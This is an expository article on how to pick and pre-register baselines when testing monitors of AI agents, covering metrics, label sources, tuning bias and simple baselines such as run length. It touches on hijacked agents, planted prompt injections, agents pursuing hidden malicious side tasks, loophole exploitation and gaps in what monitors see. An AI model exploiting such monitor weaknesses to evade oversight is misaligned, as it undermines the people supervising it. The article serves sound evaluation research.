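# Choosing and pre-registering baselines in tests of AI safety monitors

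## What a test of a monitor measures, and what it is compared with

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It can send mail, edit files, query databases or move money on a user's behalf, often over many steps and with nobody watching each one. An agent monitor is a second system that reads what the agent does and scores how likely the behaviour is to be unsafe. Some companies already monitor their own agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such monitor, which follows a long session as a whole and can pause it and alert the user.

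Researchers who propose a new monitor usually report how much better it does than some other method. That figure depends on both methods. A mediocre monitor looks good when compared with a poor one, while a simple rule that happens to work on the same test data can make an excellent monitor look pointless.

### From a trace to an alarm

A monitor's input is an agent trace, the record of one run. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set of 1,000 traces, each containing the user's requests, the agent's messages, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. The traces average nine turns and just under 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

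*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) represents a trace as a sequence of steps, τ = (s₁, …, sₘ). Each step consists of a tool's name, the arguments the agent passed to it and the output that came back. The monitor assigns the trace a numerical score f(τ) and raises an alarm if f(τ) ≥ θ. The threshold θ is chosen separately from the monitor, and raising it gives fewer false alarms but more missed cases.

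Many monitors are language models with written instructions. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) defines such a monitor as a model paired with a prompt, so rewording the prompt makes a different monitor. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), each monitor read a whole run and rated it from 0 (no concerns) to 10 (certain harm or misalignment).

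Other monitors judge one step at a time, so they need a rule for when verdicts on steps trigger an alarm for the whole run. *DreamGuard* (2026) uses a single flagged step. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) requires one "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones. When one flagged step is enough, a longer run has more chances to set off an alarm, whatever the agent did.

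Monitors also differ in how much of the trace they see. The protocol in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* removes the agent's private reasoning before the monitor scores the run. AlignmentCheck, a monitor prompt that Meta released and Abbasi and colleagues tested, gives the judging model the name and arguments of each tool call but none of the outputs. A difference in score between two monitors may therefore reflect what each was shown more than how well each judged it.

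### Where the labels come from

To score a monitor, researchers need to know which runs were unsafe. One way to find out is to inspect the environment after each run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studies agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers, and labels each run from the final contents of the database, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the transcript. But the label records whether the task succeeded, and a run can fail its task without being unsafe.

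The reverse confusion occurs in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant text in tool outputs to hijack the agent. A run counts as hijacked when a programmed check finds that the attacker's goal was reached. In 101 of the 2,294 hijacked runs that Abbasi and colleagues used, that goal was to stop the agent from finishing its task, so an unfinished task was enough for the run to count as hijacked.

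Researchers can also label a run by what they told the agent to do. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* uses 25 runs in which the agent had a hidden malicious side task and 25 in which it had none. This method takes little effort and makes the labels unambiguous, but an agent that never attempted its side task would still count as unsafe.

Researchers can also create the unsafe runs on purpose. Li and colleagues had language models generate safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario. Five reviewers checked all 1,000 traces and changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on only 5. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) likewise pair a good and a bad response to each request in *AutoMonitor-Bench*. For their hardest category, in which a model exploits a loophole in the task, they keep a case only if two experts independently agree on it. Labels made this way are dependable, but the test leaves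 out doubtful cases, which would certainly come up in a monitor's daily use.

### Recall, false alarms and rare events

Recall is the share of unsafe runs that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe runs that it flags. Recall is also called the true-positive rate, and *DreamGuard* calls it the "safety rate". Yang and colleagues report a miss rate, which is 1 minus recall, and a "false alarm rate", which is the false-positive rate.

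Precision is the share of alarms that fall on unsafe runs. Prevalence is the share of all runs that are unsafe. Recall and the false-positive rate each concern one class of run only, so neither moves when unsafe runs become rarer, provided the runs within each class stay alike. Precision does move. If π is the prevalence,

precision = (π × recall) ÷ (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate).

If 2% of 10,000 runs are unsafe, there are 200 unsafe runs and 9,800 safe ones. A monitor with a recall of 80% flags 160 of the unsafe runs and misses 40. If its false-positive rate is only 5%, it still flags 490 safe runs, so about 25% of the 650 alarms a reviewer receives are real.

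On a test set in which half of the 10,000 runs are unsafe, the same monitor raises 4,000 true alarms and 250 false ones, so its precision is 94%. Most published tests are closer to this case than to the one with 2% prevalence. In eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. The 2% is an illustration, because nobody knows the true prevalence in deployment. The language-model auditor in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* caught 81.5% of unsafe runs on one benchmark and flagged 11.8% of safe ones. At those rates and a prevalence of 2%, its precision would be about 12%.

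The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with 1 minus precision, even in print. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream safety monitors fall on safe runs, and calls this a high false-positive rate. That share of alarms is 1 minus precision, whereas the false-positive rate is the share of safe runs that trigger an alarm. In the worked example above, the false-positive rate is 5% and 1 minus precision is 75%.

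All these quantities except prevalence need a threshold. The most common measure that does not need one is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. AUROC equals the probability that a random unsafe run scores higher than a random safe one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

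AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it averages over the whole curve, including false-positive rates at which no one would run a monitor. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* objects that at high false-positive rates, the alarms would overwhelm the more intensive review that follows. AUROC can be a poor guide to how many failures a monitor detects at a low false-positive rate. One monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.745 on a set of 1,882 runs, but when limited to 5% false alarms it detected only 4.8% of the failures, about as many as flagging one run in twenty at random would have caught. On ATBench its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.779, but it detected 31.1% of the unsafe runs.

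### Baselines and the gain over them

A baseline is the method researchers compare a new monitor against. The gain is the new monitor's score minus the baseline's score on the same test and metric.

*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) shows how much a monitor's measured gain depends on the baseline. It tests an activation probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, on six benchmarks of agent traces. The probe averages 62.6 points, while three released guard models average 40.8, 51.8 and 61.1, so the gain is 21.8, 10.8 or 1.5 points depending on the guard. The two weaker guards were built to judge the content of conversations, and only the strongest was built for agent traces. The strongest guard scores higher than the probe on four of the six benchmarks, and the probe's lead in the average comes from the other two.

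Published detectors are one kind of baseline among several, and each kind answers a different question.

| Baseline | What it does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Scores runs at random, or flags all of them | Does the monitor's score carry any information about safety? |
| Content-blind rule | Uses only the shape of a run, such as its length | Could one score as well without reading the run? |
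| Surface-text classifier | Counts words or looks for fixed phrases | Do telltale words give the unsafe runs away? |
| Prompted monitor | A language model judges the trace from instructions, with no training for the task | Is the new method worth building if one can simply ask a model? |
| Published detector | Applies a monitor that others have released | Does the new monitor improve on existing work? |
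| Human reviewer | A person reads the trace and judges it | How well can people do against these labels? |

Chance is worth reporting as a baseline, even though it is a low one. In *R-Judge* (2024), an early benchmark of safety judgement on agent traces, most language models scored below chance. Models have since improved a great deal, and Li and colleagues report 90.8% accuracy for GPT-5.2 on the same benchmark. A low baseline still matters on their own, harder benchmark because they rank monitors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Of its 1,000 traces, 497 are unsafe, so a rule that flags every trace has a recall of 100%, a precision of 49.7% and an F1 of 66.4%. Ten of the seventeen models they tested score lower than that. The best, GPT-5.4, reaches 76.7%, only 10.3 points above the rule.

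Scores can differ just as much between the other kinds of baseline. On AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic hijacked runs, Abbasi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.830 for a classifier that sees only ten summary features, such as the number of calls and the length of the tool outputs. AlignmentCheck, a prompted monitor running on an open model, reached 0.856. A classifier on weighted word counts (TF-IDF, which gives most weight to words that are frequent in one text and rare in the rest) reached 0.999. A new monitor with an AUROC of 0.900 would beat chance by 0.400, the summary features by 0.070 and the prompted monitor by 0.044, but it would lose to the word counts by 0.099. The word counts do so well because the generator gave each category of run its own template wording, so the last comparison is the most informative about the benchmark.

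Human reviewers are the most expensive baseline, and their scores need careful interpretation. Li and colleagues asked three graduate students with a background in agent safety to name the type of failure in 50 unsafe traces. The students matched the benchmark's label 67.3% of the time, while the best model matched it 16.5% of the time on the full set of unsafe traces. The samples differ, but hardly enough to explain a gap of that size. Still, the students disagreed with the benchmark about a third of the time, so part of any monitor's error on this task reflects disagreement about the categories. The study also doesn't show how well the same students would do on the simpler task of judging whether a trace is safe or unsafe.

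### Choices that can wait for the results

Pre-registration is a dated, unalterable record of hypotheses, baselines and planned analysis that researchers make before the results exist. It lets readers tell which parts of an analysis were planned and which were decided on later. Researchers in psychology, medicine and economics have used it widely for about a decade, and *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a version for machine learning.

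Without such a record, researchers can still make many choices after seeing the scores. Hofman and colleagues list the outcome to predict, the split between training and test data, data filtering, the metric, training details and the baselines. For a monitor, the list could also include the threshold and the rule that turns verdicts on individual steps into an alarm.

A monitor's score can depend on which runs the researcher counts as safe. When an attacker tries to hijack an agent and fails, the researcher can count the run as safe or leave it out. Abbasi and colleagues trained a classifier on AgentDrift, tested it on AgentDojo both ways, and published both results. Its AUROC was 0.473, no better than chance, when the failed attacks were left out, and 0.626 when 4,987 of them were added as safe runs. Either definition is defensible, so a researcher who had seen both results and wanted to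 show that the classifier transfers could choose the definition that gave the higher score.

Researchers have the same freedom in choosing baselines. They can drop one that turns out too strong, swap one guard model for another, or report the comparison on whichever metric shows the wider gap. They also commonly tune their own method more than its rivals. None of this requires bad faith, because it is easy to find a respectable reason for each decision afterwards. The remaining questions are how much the choice of baseline changes a reported gain in practice, and whether researchers can fix that choice before they know the results.

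## How unequal tuning and selection inflate a gain

Most machine-learning methods have settings that researchers must choose, such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data or, for a prompted monitor, the wording of the prompt. They try several combinations and keep the one that scores best. The number of combinations they try before the final test is the method's tuning budget. A new method usually gets a larger budget than its baseline because its inventors have been adjusting it for months. This extra tuning can produce a gain even when the two methods are equally good.

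### The parts of a reported gain

Call the new monitor A and the baseline B. Let A(n) be the score that A would average on fresh data after n tuning trials, and let m be the number of trials its inventors really ran. The score they report is A(m) plus an error ε, which comes from the particular runs in the test set. For the baseline, let k be the number of trials and δ the error. Then, for any budget n that one imagines giving to both methods,

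reported gain = [A(n) − B(n)] + [(B(n) − B(k)) − (A(n) − A(m))] + [ε − δ].

The bracketed terms are the real difference at equal effort, the difference in tuning, and the difference in luck. The difference in tuning is what the baseline would still gain from a budget of n, minus what the new monitor would still gain.

Suppose a new monitor has an AUROC of 0.90 and its baseline 0.85. Someone then tunes the baseline as thoroughly as the monitor, and it reaches 0.88. On a large fresh test set, the monitor scores 0.89. Of the reported gain of 0.05, 0.03 came from unequal tuning, 0.01 came from luck, and 0.01 is a real difference.

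When researchers compare many versions on the test set and publish the best, they tend to pick one whose error happens to be favourable, so ε is positive on average. If they chose what to report before seeing the test scores, luck would cancel out over many studies.

### How much a tuning budget is worth

*Show Your Work*, a 2019 paper on reporting standards in language processing, contains a formula for what a budget buys. *Show Your Work* assumes that the researcher draws n settings at random and independently, and then keeps the best. The best score is at most v only if all n scores are at most v, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. The expected best score is therefore

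E[best of n] = Σ v × (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ),

where the sum runs over all the scores v that occurred. The researcher estimates P(V ≤ v) as the share of completed trials that scored v or less, so the calculation needs no further training. For n = 1 it gives the plain average.

Suppose three trials scored 0.70, 0.72 and 0.77. For n = 2, the formula weights them by 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, which gives an expected best of two of 0.746. This is slightly too low because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice. Averaging the better score over the three distinct pairs gives 0.753. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that the original estimator is biased, found that it errs on the low side, and derived an unbiased one. The bias matters most when a researcher has run few trials.

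Now take two equally good methods whose scores vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of n trials leads a single trial by these amounts on average:

| Trials | Expected lead over a single trial |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.031 |
| 50 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.065 |

A researcher who tries 50 settings for the new method and runs the baseline once can expect a gain of about 0.045 even if the new method is no better. With five trials for the baseline, the expected gain is still about 0.022. The first few trials raise the best score far more than later ones do, so even five trials remove about half of the distortion.

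Picking the best of several trials raises a method's reported score above its average by an amount proportional to the standard deviation of its scores. A method that is more sensitive to its settings therefore gains more from the same number of trials. If one method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the other's 0.01, picking the best of 50 trials adds about 0.045 to the first and 0.022 to the second.

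Even when two methods are tuned equally, the difference between them can depend on how much tuning each gets. *Show Your Work* compares a logistic regression on word counts with a small neural network at sorting sentences into five grades of sentiment, using 50 random trials for each. The logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy below about 10 trials, and the neural network had the higher expected accuracy with more. The best validation accuracy was 39.8% for the logistic regression and 40.5% for the network. One training run took 1.56 seconds for the logistic regression and 39 seconds for the network, so if both were given equal computing time instead of equal trials, the logistic regression would stay ahead over a wider range of tuning effort.

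The same formula can be inverted to estimate how many trials it would take on average to reach a published score. For SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the estimate was 2 trials for the word-overlap baseline and 20 for the model the original paper proposed. With a large budget, every model improved substantially on its published score, and the ranking changed with the budget. The trial counts are rough because the original paper doesn't report which settings were searched, so the re-testers had to choose plausible ranges.

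Readers can rarely make this correction themselves. In a random sample of 50 papers from a leading 2018 conference on language processing, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials.

### What a held-out test set removes

A held-out test set is data that researchers leave untouched until they have made every choice. They compare settings on separate validation data, pick one, and score it once on the test set. Because the test data played no part in the choice, chance is as likely to lower the chosen setting's score as to raise it. This removes the bias from picking a setting that scored well by luck. The test score still has some random error, which shrinks as the test set grows.

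A held-out test set doesn't correct for unequal tuning. A well-tuned monitor is better at spotting unsafe runs, so it will outscore a poorly tuned one on new data too. The measured difference is accurate, but it doesn't show which method would be better if both were tuned equally well.

The lead of 0.045 in the example above could come from real differences in quality among the 50 settings, from measurement noise, or from both. The best setting will keep its lead on new data if the differences in score are all real, and will fall back to the average if they are all noise. If both contribute, and still assuming normal distributions, the share of the lead that remains equals the share of the variance that comes from real differences. If half of the variance is noise, about 0.022 of the 0.045 remains.

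The noise in a measured accuracy depends mainly on the number of runs. For a monitor with a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points on 50 runs, 2.0 on 400 and 1.3 on 1,000. Settings tested on the same runs share part of that error, so their scores will spread less than these figures suggest. Even so, picking the best of many prompts by their scores on a 50-run test set could easily produce a gain of several points.

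Luck seems to matter less on large public benchmarks than one might fear. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) reviewed 107 papers that criticise evaluation practice in various areas of machine learning. Researchers had reused some popular test sets for a decade, including the ImageNet image collection and data from more than 100 public competitions, with little or no overfitting. Most of that evidence concerns classification, and the benchmarks are much larger than most collections of agent traces.

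Someone who tries enough variants of a method and keeps the best can get a gain by luck alone. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) cites a spurious gain of 1.82% in image classification from keeping the best of 10,000 random seeds. A seed only fixes the random numbers used in training, so one seed is not a better method than another.

### How a baseline becomes weak

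Besides giving a baseline too few trials, researchers can run it on its default settings or on settings that its inventors chose for other data. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) describes a film-recommendation paper in which two baselines used settings from their original publications and the tuning of the others was not reported. Leech and colleagues call this neglect "nerfing" and extend the term to prompts, since a prompt that suits one language model may not suit another. For prompted monitors, work on the prompt therefore counts as tuning.

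Researchers who copy a baseline's score from an earlier paper don't have to run the baseline themselves, but they also copy any mistake in the original run. A score that several papers have copied looks well established even though it comes from one run.

A baseline can also get less data or computing power than the new method, or be an outdated version. Either can make a comparison misleading even if every reported score is accurate. Leech and colleagues report that when Google launched its Gemini model, it compared a score from a majority vote over 32 answers with a GPT-4 Turbo score obtained without such a vote. They also report that Anthropic compared Claude 3 with GPT-4 when the stronger GPT-4 Turbo was already available.

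Different implementations of the same method can perform very differently. Liao and colleagues cite a comparison of three implementations of one reinforcement-learning algorithm on the same simulated task, in which the best averaged a reward of nearly 2,000 and another only 500. A researcher who downloads a poor implementation has a weak baseline even before any tuning.

Finally, the researchers may leave out a simple method that would have done well. Ellis and Patel, in *Bias in Machine Learning Associated With Weak Baselines, Data Leakage*, used health records and blood samples from the UK Biobank to predict 607 diseases. For most of them, a model given only a person's age, sex and education came within 10% of the mean AUROC of a model that was also given blood measurements. A difference of 10% would matter to a doctor, so the measurements may well be useful for some diseases. But readers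 can't tell which ones if a paper reports only the full model's AUROC.

### What happened when others retuned the baselines

Between 2017 and 2024, several groups remeasured published gains in other fields using stronger baselines. The particular methods they studied are now dated, but their studies still provide the best available measurements of how large each part of a gain can be.

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), Melis, Dyer and Blunsom retuned both sides of a comparison, which few others have done. They compared the LSTM, a type of neural network from 1997 that processes text word by word, with two newer designs meant to replace it. The usual measure was perplexity, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 60 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing evenly among 60 words. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection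 of text, the published perplexity was 65.4 for one of the newer designs, the recurrent highway network, and 69.0 for an LSTM of similar size.

Melis and colleagues tuned all the designs with the same automatic tuner, which ran about 1,500 trials in one case they describe. The best LSTM reached 58.3 and the highway network 62.2. The highway network, the newer design, had led by 3.6 points in published results but trailed by 3.9 at equal tuning effort. Retuning and a better set-up had improved the LSTM by 10.7 points and the highway network by only 3.2. In terms of the split above, the published lead of 3.6 consists of a real difference of −3.9 and a tuning difference of 7.5.

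They also checked for luck by retraining the winning models from new random seeds. Scores varied by about 0.4, and they concluded that a gap of 1.0 was robust. Random variation was therefore far too small to explain the published lead. The reversal did not hold on a third dataset, where their models fell slightly short of the published record after training for only about a tenth as long as the highway network's inventors had trained theirs.

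In document search, Lin (2018) raised the doubts in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*. He took two recent papers, which he did not name, and rebuilt their comparisons on Robust04, a collection of news articles with about 250 search topics. His baseline combined BM25, a decades-old formula that scores a document by the query words it contains, with RM3, which expands the query with words from the first results. He searched the settings of both systematically. He measured average precision, which is high when the relevant documents rank near the top.

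The best neural model in one paper scored 0.2971, against 0.2865 for the paper's strongest baseline. Lin's tuned baseline scored 0.2973, which eliminated the gain, although the neural model still had slightly higher precision in the first 20 results. In the other paper, the best model scored 0.272 and the best baseline scored 0.250, while Lin's baseline scored 0.2991. BM25 alone scored 0.238 in that paper and 0.2528 in Lin's test, a difference of 0.015 that comes from tuning and implementation. Adding query expansion, which the paper had left out, raised Lin's score by another 0.046, about three times the gain from tuning and implementation.

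Lin suspected that tuning was the largest reason for such differences in general. His explanation was that tuning a baseline carefully only makes the new method's win smaller. He also said that two examples don't establish how common the problem is, so Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, collected 109 papers with results on Robust04. In 36 of them, the baseline scored below the median entry of the 2004 contest that the collection was made for. In 65, even the best result was below BM25 with query expansion at its default settings. The highest score they found dated from 2009. Some of these papers had aims other than accuracy, such as speed, so not all 65 count as failures.

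Yang and colleagues tested whether the gains from newer methods would add to those of a stronger baseline. They placed five neural models on top of the tuned baseline, which scored 0.3033. Four of them changed the score by between −0.004 and +0.002. The fifth raised it to 0.3152, a statistically significant gain of 0.012. In its original publication, that model had gained 0.024 over a weaker baseline. A weak baseline can therefore exaggerate a real improvement, and testing against a strong one shows how much of the gain remains.

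Recommender systems, which predict what a user will want to watch or buy, gave similar results. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found 18 papers proposing neural recommenders at four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, and could reproduce 7. They then added simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, and tried 35 settings for each. In 6 of the 7 cases, one of the simple methods often beat the neural one. One original paper hadn't compared its method with a rule that recommends the most popular items to everyone. On one dataset, that rule put the right item in its top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural method.

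The seventh method clearly beat all of these baselines but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. The published code for two of the seven papers showed that the researchers had chosen the number of training passes by looking at the test set. This let them select for lucky results, which a held-out test set should prevent.

This re-evaluation tuned the simple methods afresh but ran the neural ones on their inventors' settings. That inequality is a limited concern here, because the inventors had chosen those settings for the same datasets. In a longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural approaches.

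Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, showed that a poor baseline result can go uncorrected for years. They studied MovieLens 10M, a set of ten million film ratings on which researchers compare methods by the typical error of their predicted ratings. An earlier paper had reported an error of 0.8197 for a standard method called Bayesian matrix factorisation. Over five years, newly proposed methods lowered the best reported error to 0.7634. When Rendle and colleagues reran the standard method with a careful set-up, they got 0.7633. With additions that were already about a decade old, they reached 0.7485.

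The papers on this benchmark had followed good practice in other respects. Many gave standard deviations, and the differences were statistically significant. One paper gave a standard deviation of 0.0004 for the standard method, but the method's old score and its rerun score differ by 0.0564, about 140 times as much. A significance test measures how much a score varies within one set-up, so it can't detect that the set-up is bad.

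Searching over settings isn't always enough either. Rendle and colleagues point out that a method may depend on details that nobody lists as settings, such as shuffling the training data or centring it first. Someone experienced with the method would handle these without thinking, so counting trials understates the advantage inventors have with their own method. Rendle and colleagues concede that the newer methods might also have improved with more care, so their result doesn't establish which method is best.

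The widest survey of this kind concerns fluid simulation, where researchers use machine learning to try to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical programs do. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 82 articles that compared the speed of the two approaches, of which 76 claimed that machine learning did better. They checked whether each of these 76 articles followed two rules. The article had to compare speed at equal accuracy or accuracy at equal speed, and the numerical program had to be an efficient one for that problem. Of the 76 articles, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule.

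The rule about equal accuracy matters because every numerical program runs faster at a coarser resolution. Without the rule, a program run at a coarse resolution could appear a hundred times faster than the same program run at a fine one. Researchers can make the same mistake with monitors by comparing recall at different false-positive rates.

McGreivy and Hakim also reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In nine, the stronger baseline was at least 100 times as fast as the original, and in seven it beat the machine-learning solver. They had concentrated on highly cited articles about simpler problems, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. The verdicts on the 76 articles are also their own judgments. They also noticed that articles with a fair comparison tended to report smaller improvements, so a very large gain is a reason to check the baseline first.

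Most of these studies were written by people who doubted the results and chose fields where they expected trouble, so the shares of 79% and 11 in 12 can't be applied to machine learning as a whole. Leech and colleagues say that their catalogue of bad practices doesn't show how common those practices are. The variety of fields affected is more persuasive than the percentages. Liao and colleagues list similar findings for graph learning, reinforcement learning, clinical prediction and the reconstruction of 3D shapes, among others. It would be surprising if tests of agent monitors, a younger field with fewer settled baselines, didn't have the same problem.

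### Retuned optimizers in 2025

More recent evidence comes from language model training, where researchers have a strong reason to want accurate results because mistakes are expensive. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training. AdamW has been the usual choice for years, and many papers have proposed replacements, typically claimed to reach the same quality 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

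In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives. They traced part of the alternatives' claimed speed-up over AdamW to a training recipe for AdamW that at least five earlier papers had adopted from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, so one badly chosen baseline setting was enough to account for a claimed gain of that size.

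For their own comparison, they tuned every optimizer by changing one setting at a time and repeating the cycle until nothing improved. They did this separately for six combinations of model size and amount of training data, then extrapolated from the results to choose settings for the largest model. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and for models of 1.2 billion parameters, the best alternatives were only about 1.1 times as fast.

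They also found that giving all optimizers the same settings is unfair. The best weight decay, for example, was about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, so fixing it at either value makes one of them perform badly. The ranking of two optimizers can also flip in the last phase of training, so a researcher who stops early to save money may pick the wrong winner.

The improvements that remain are modest but probably real. Kimi K2, a large language model, was trained with a variant of Muon, one of the faster optimizers in the study. A concurrent study by Semenov and colleagues agreed on many points but ranked two other optimizers ahead of Muon. By Wen and colleagues' account, this is mostly because Semenov and colleagues used a much smaller batch size, the amount of text the model processes between adjustments, in their most thoroughly tuned experiments. They also say that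 Semenov and colleagues used lower learning rates in their larger experiments and didn't tune those rates for every optimizer. Still, both groups set out to compare optimizers carefully and found different winners, so equal tuning narrows the range of defensible answers but doesn't always leave just one.

### When a baseline can go untuned

Researchers sometimes reply that a baseline is only there to give readers a sense of scale, and that tuning it as hard as the new method would be a waste. One of the two papers Lin discussed, for example, ran its main experiments on another collection and reported Robust04 results mainly for context. Lin accepted that aim but thought the paper should still have included a mature method so that readers could see how good the results were in absolute terms.

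Whether a baseline should be tuned depends on what the researchers want to claim. Some baselines, such as chance or a rule that flags every run, have no settings to tune. If a company wants to know what it would gain by replacing its current monitor, the right baseline is that monitor as it stands, even if its prompt is bad. The measured gain is then correct for the company's decision, but it doesn't show that the new method caused the gain, since a few hours of work on the old prompt might have achieved as much.

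An untuned baseline is also enough when it beats the method being tested. *Show Your Work* makes the general point that if the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it more trials won't change the conclusion. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause may be the method, the budget or both, so weak tuning of a baseline casts doubt on a reported gain.

A very large gap can also rule out unequal tuning as the explanation, though less reliably. If the standard deviation between trials is 0.02, picking the best of even 1,000 trials would add only about 0.065 on average, so ordinary tuning probably wouldn't close a gap of 0.20. But this assumes that the trials cover the settings that matter. On MovieLens 10M they evidently didn't, and the published variation was no guide to how far the baseline could still improve.

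The reply that a baseline score is only a reference point fails once a paper claims that its method outperforms the baseline, because readers will take that as a statement about the methods. Researchers also can't control how others will use a score they publish as a reference point. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that several later papers used one of the neural recommenders they had re-examined as a state-of-the-art baseline, although simple methods beat it on one dataset and a linear model beat it on the other.

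Equal tuning effort is hard to define. The same number of trials takes more computing time for a slow method than a fast one, and a well-known method benefits from years of other people's experience with its settings. Researchers can still plan equal tuning budgets in advance, in trials or computing time, and report the budget beside each score. Readers can then judge how much of a gain might come from tuning.

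## Simple baselines: run length, step position and word counts

A rule that counts the steps in a run has no settings, so researchers cannot weaken it by failing to tune it. Although it ignores what the agent did, it can perform nearly as well as a new monitor, or better, because safe and unsafe runs often differ in ways, such as length, that have little to do with safety.

Agents that are failing may keep trying, which makes their runs longer. Annotators may mark the step where a run went wrong at the same point in most runs. A language model that writes test data may use different stock phrases for unsafe and safe runs. The difference in length can reflect how agents really behave, and it may persist in deployment. Label positions and stock phrases come from how the dataset was built, so a monitor that relies on them is likely to fail elsewhere.

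Run length and step position serve as content-blind baselines, while word counts and lists of fixed phrases serve as surface-text baselines.

### Run length

Naagarajan and Streif measured how well run length alone identifies silent failures by their customer-service agents. In a silent failure, the agent leaves the task undone, raises no error and ends with a fluent reply. Their main test set has 660 runs by an agent built on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, and only 64 succeeded.

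Their detector uses the agent's internal activations and needs no failed runs for calibration. Just before each step t, it records a vector h_t of d activations. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of each coordinate come from successful runs only. The score of a step is

z_t = ‖(h_t − μ) ÷ σ‖ ÷ √d,

which is its typical distance from normal, in standard deviations. The score of a run is the highest z_t among its steps. When they scored a successful run, they left it out of the reference, since a run would otherwise look normal partly by comparison with itself.

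The detector's AUROC is 0.787 on all runs, 0.783 on airline tasks and 0.794 on retail tasks. Its gain depends heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline | AUROC, all runs | Gain, all runs | Gain, airline | Gain, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 0.433 | 0.354 | 0.366 | 0.273 |
| Text embedding | 0.551 | 0.236 | 0.089 | 0.182 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.147 | 0.043 | 0.338 |
| Step count | 0.716 | 0.071 | 0.014 | 0.209 |

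The text embedding baseline turns the agent's messages into a vector and measures its distance from the average successful run. The judge was one model with one prompt, and it called 99% of the runs failures, so the gain over it is the least informative in the table, even though it is the largest. Step count beats the other three baselines and two kinds of published anomaly detector that Naagarajan and Streif rebuilt, which reached 0.670 and 0.619.

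The paper describes three tests specified in advance. Two compared the detector with transcript length and with the text embedding, and both clearly favoured the detector (p < 0.001). The third tested whether the detector and the embedding were equivalent. None of the three covers step count, and the paper reports no significance test for the 0.071 gap between it and the detector. The 95% intervals overlap, at 0.708 to 0.857 for the detector and 0.652 to 0.777 for step count, which leaves the gap unproven. The overlap doesn't show that the gap is due to chance, though, because both methods scored the same runs and a paired test might still find a significant difference.

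This omission matters because the paper's own standard is the gain over the best matched content-blind rule. For detection, the paper gives transcript length as that rule, even though step count scores higher.

On airline tasks, failing agents work longer before they give up, and the detector beats step count by only 0.014. On retail tasks, failed runs have slightly shorter transcripts than successful ones, and the detector beats step count by 0.209. Only 18 of the 460 retail runs succeeded, so the retail figures are imprecise.

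The gain over the text embedding is larger when all runs are pooled than in either domain alone. The pooled AUROC also compares failed airline runs with successful retail runs, so a baseline whose scores are generally higher in one domain can do badly on the pooled set even if it ranks runs well within each domain.

The detector's score may partly reflect the number of steps in a run. It takes the highest score in a run, and the highest of twenty scores tends to exceed the highest of five. When Naagarajan and Streif removed the part of each score that transcript length predicts, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679. They also tried averaging over the steps, which doesn't favor long runs in this way. On one set of 165 runs the AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.781 to 0.762, but on another set of 150 it fell from 0.810 to 0.651. They suggest that the maximum does well on agent tasks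 because the step where the agent gives up stands out, and averaging dilutes it. Either this or run length could explain these results.

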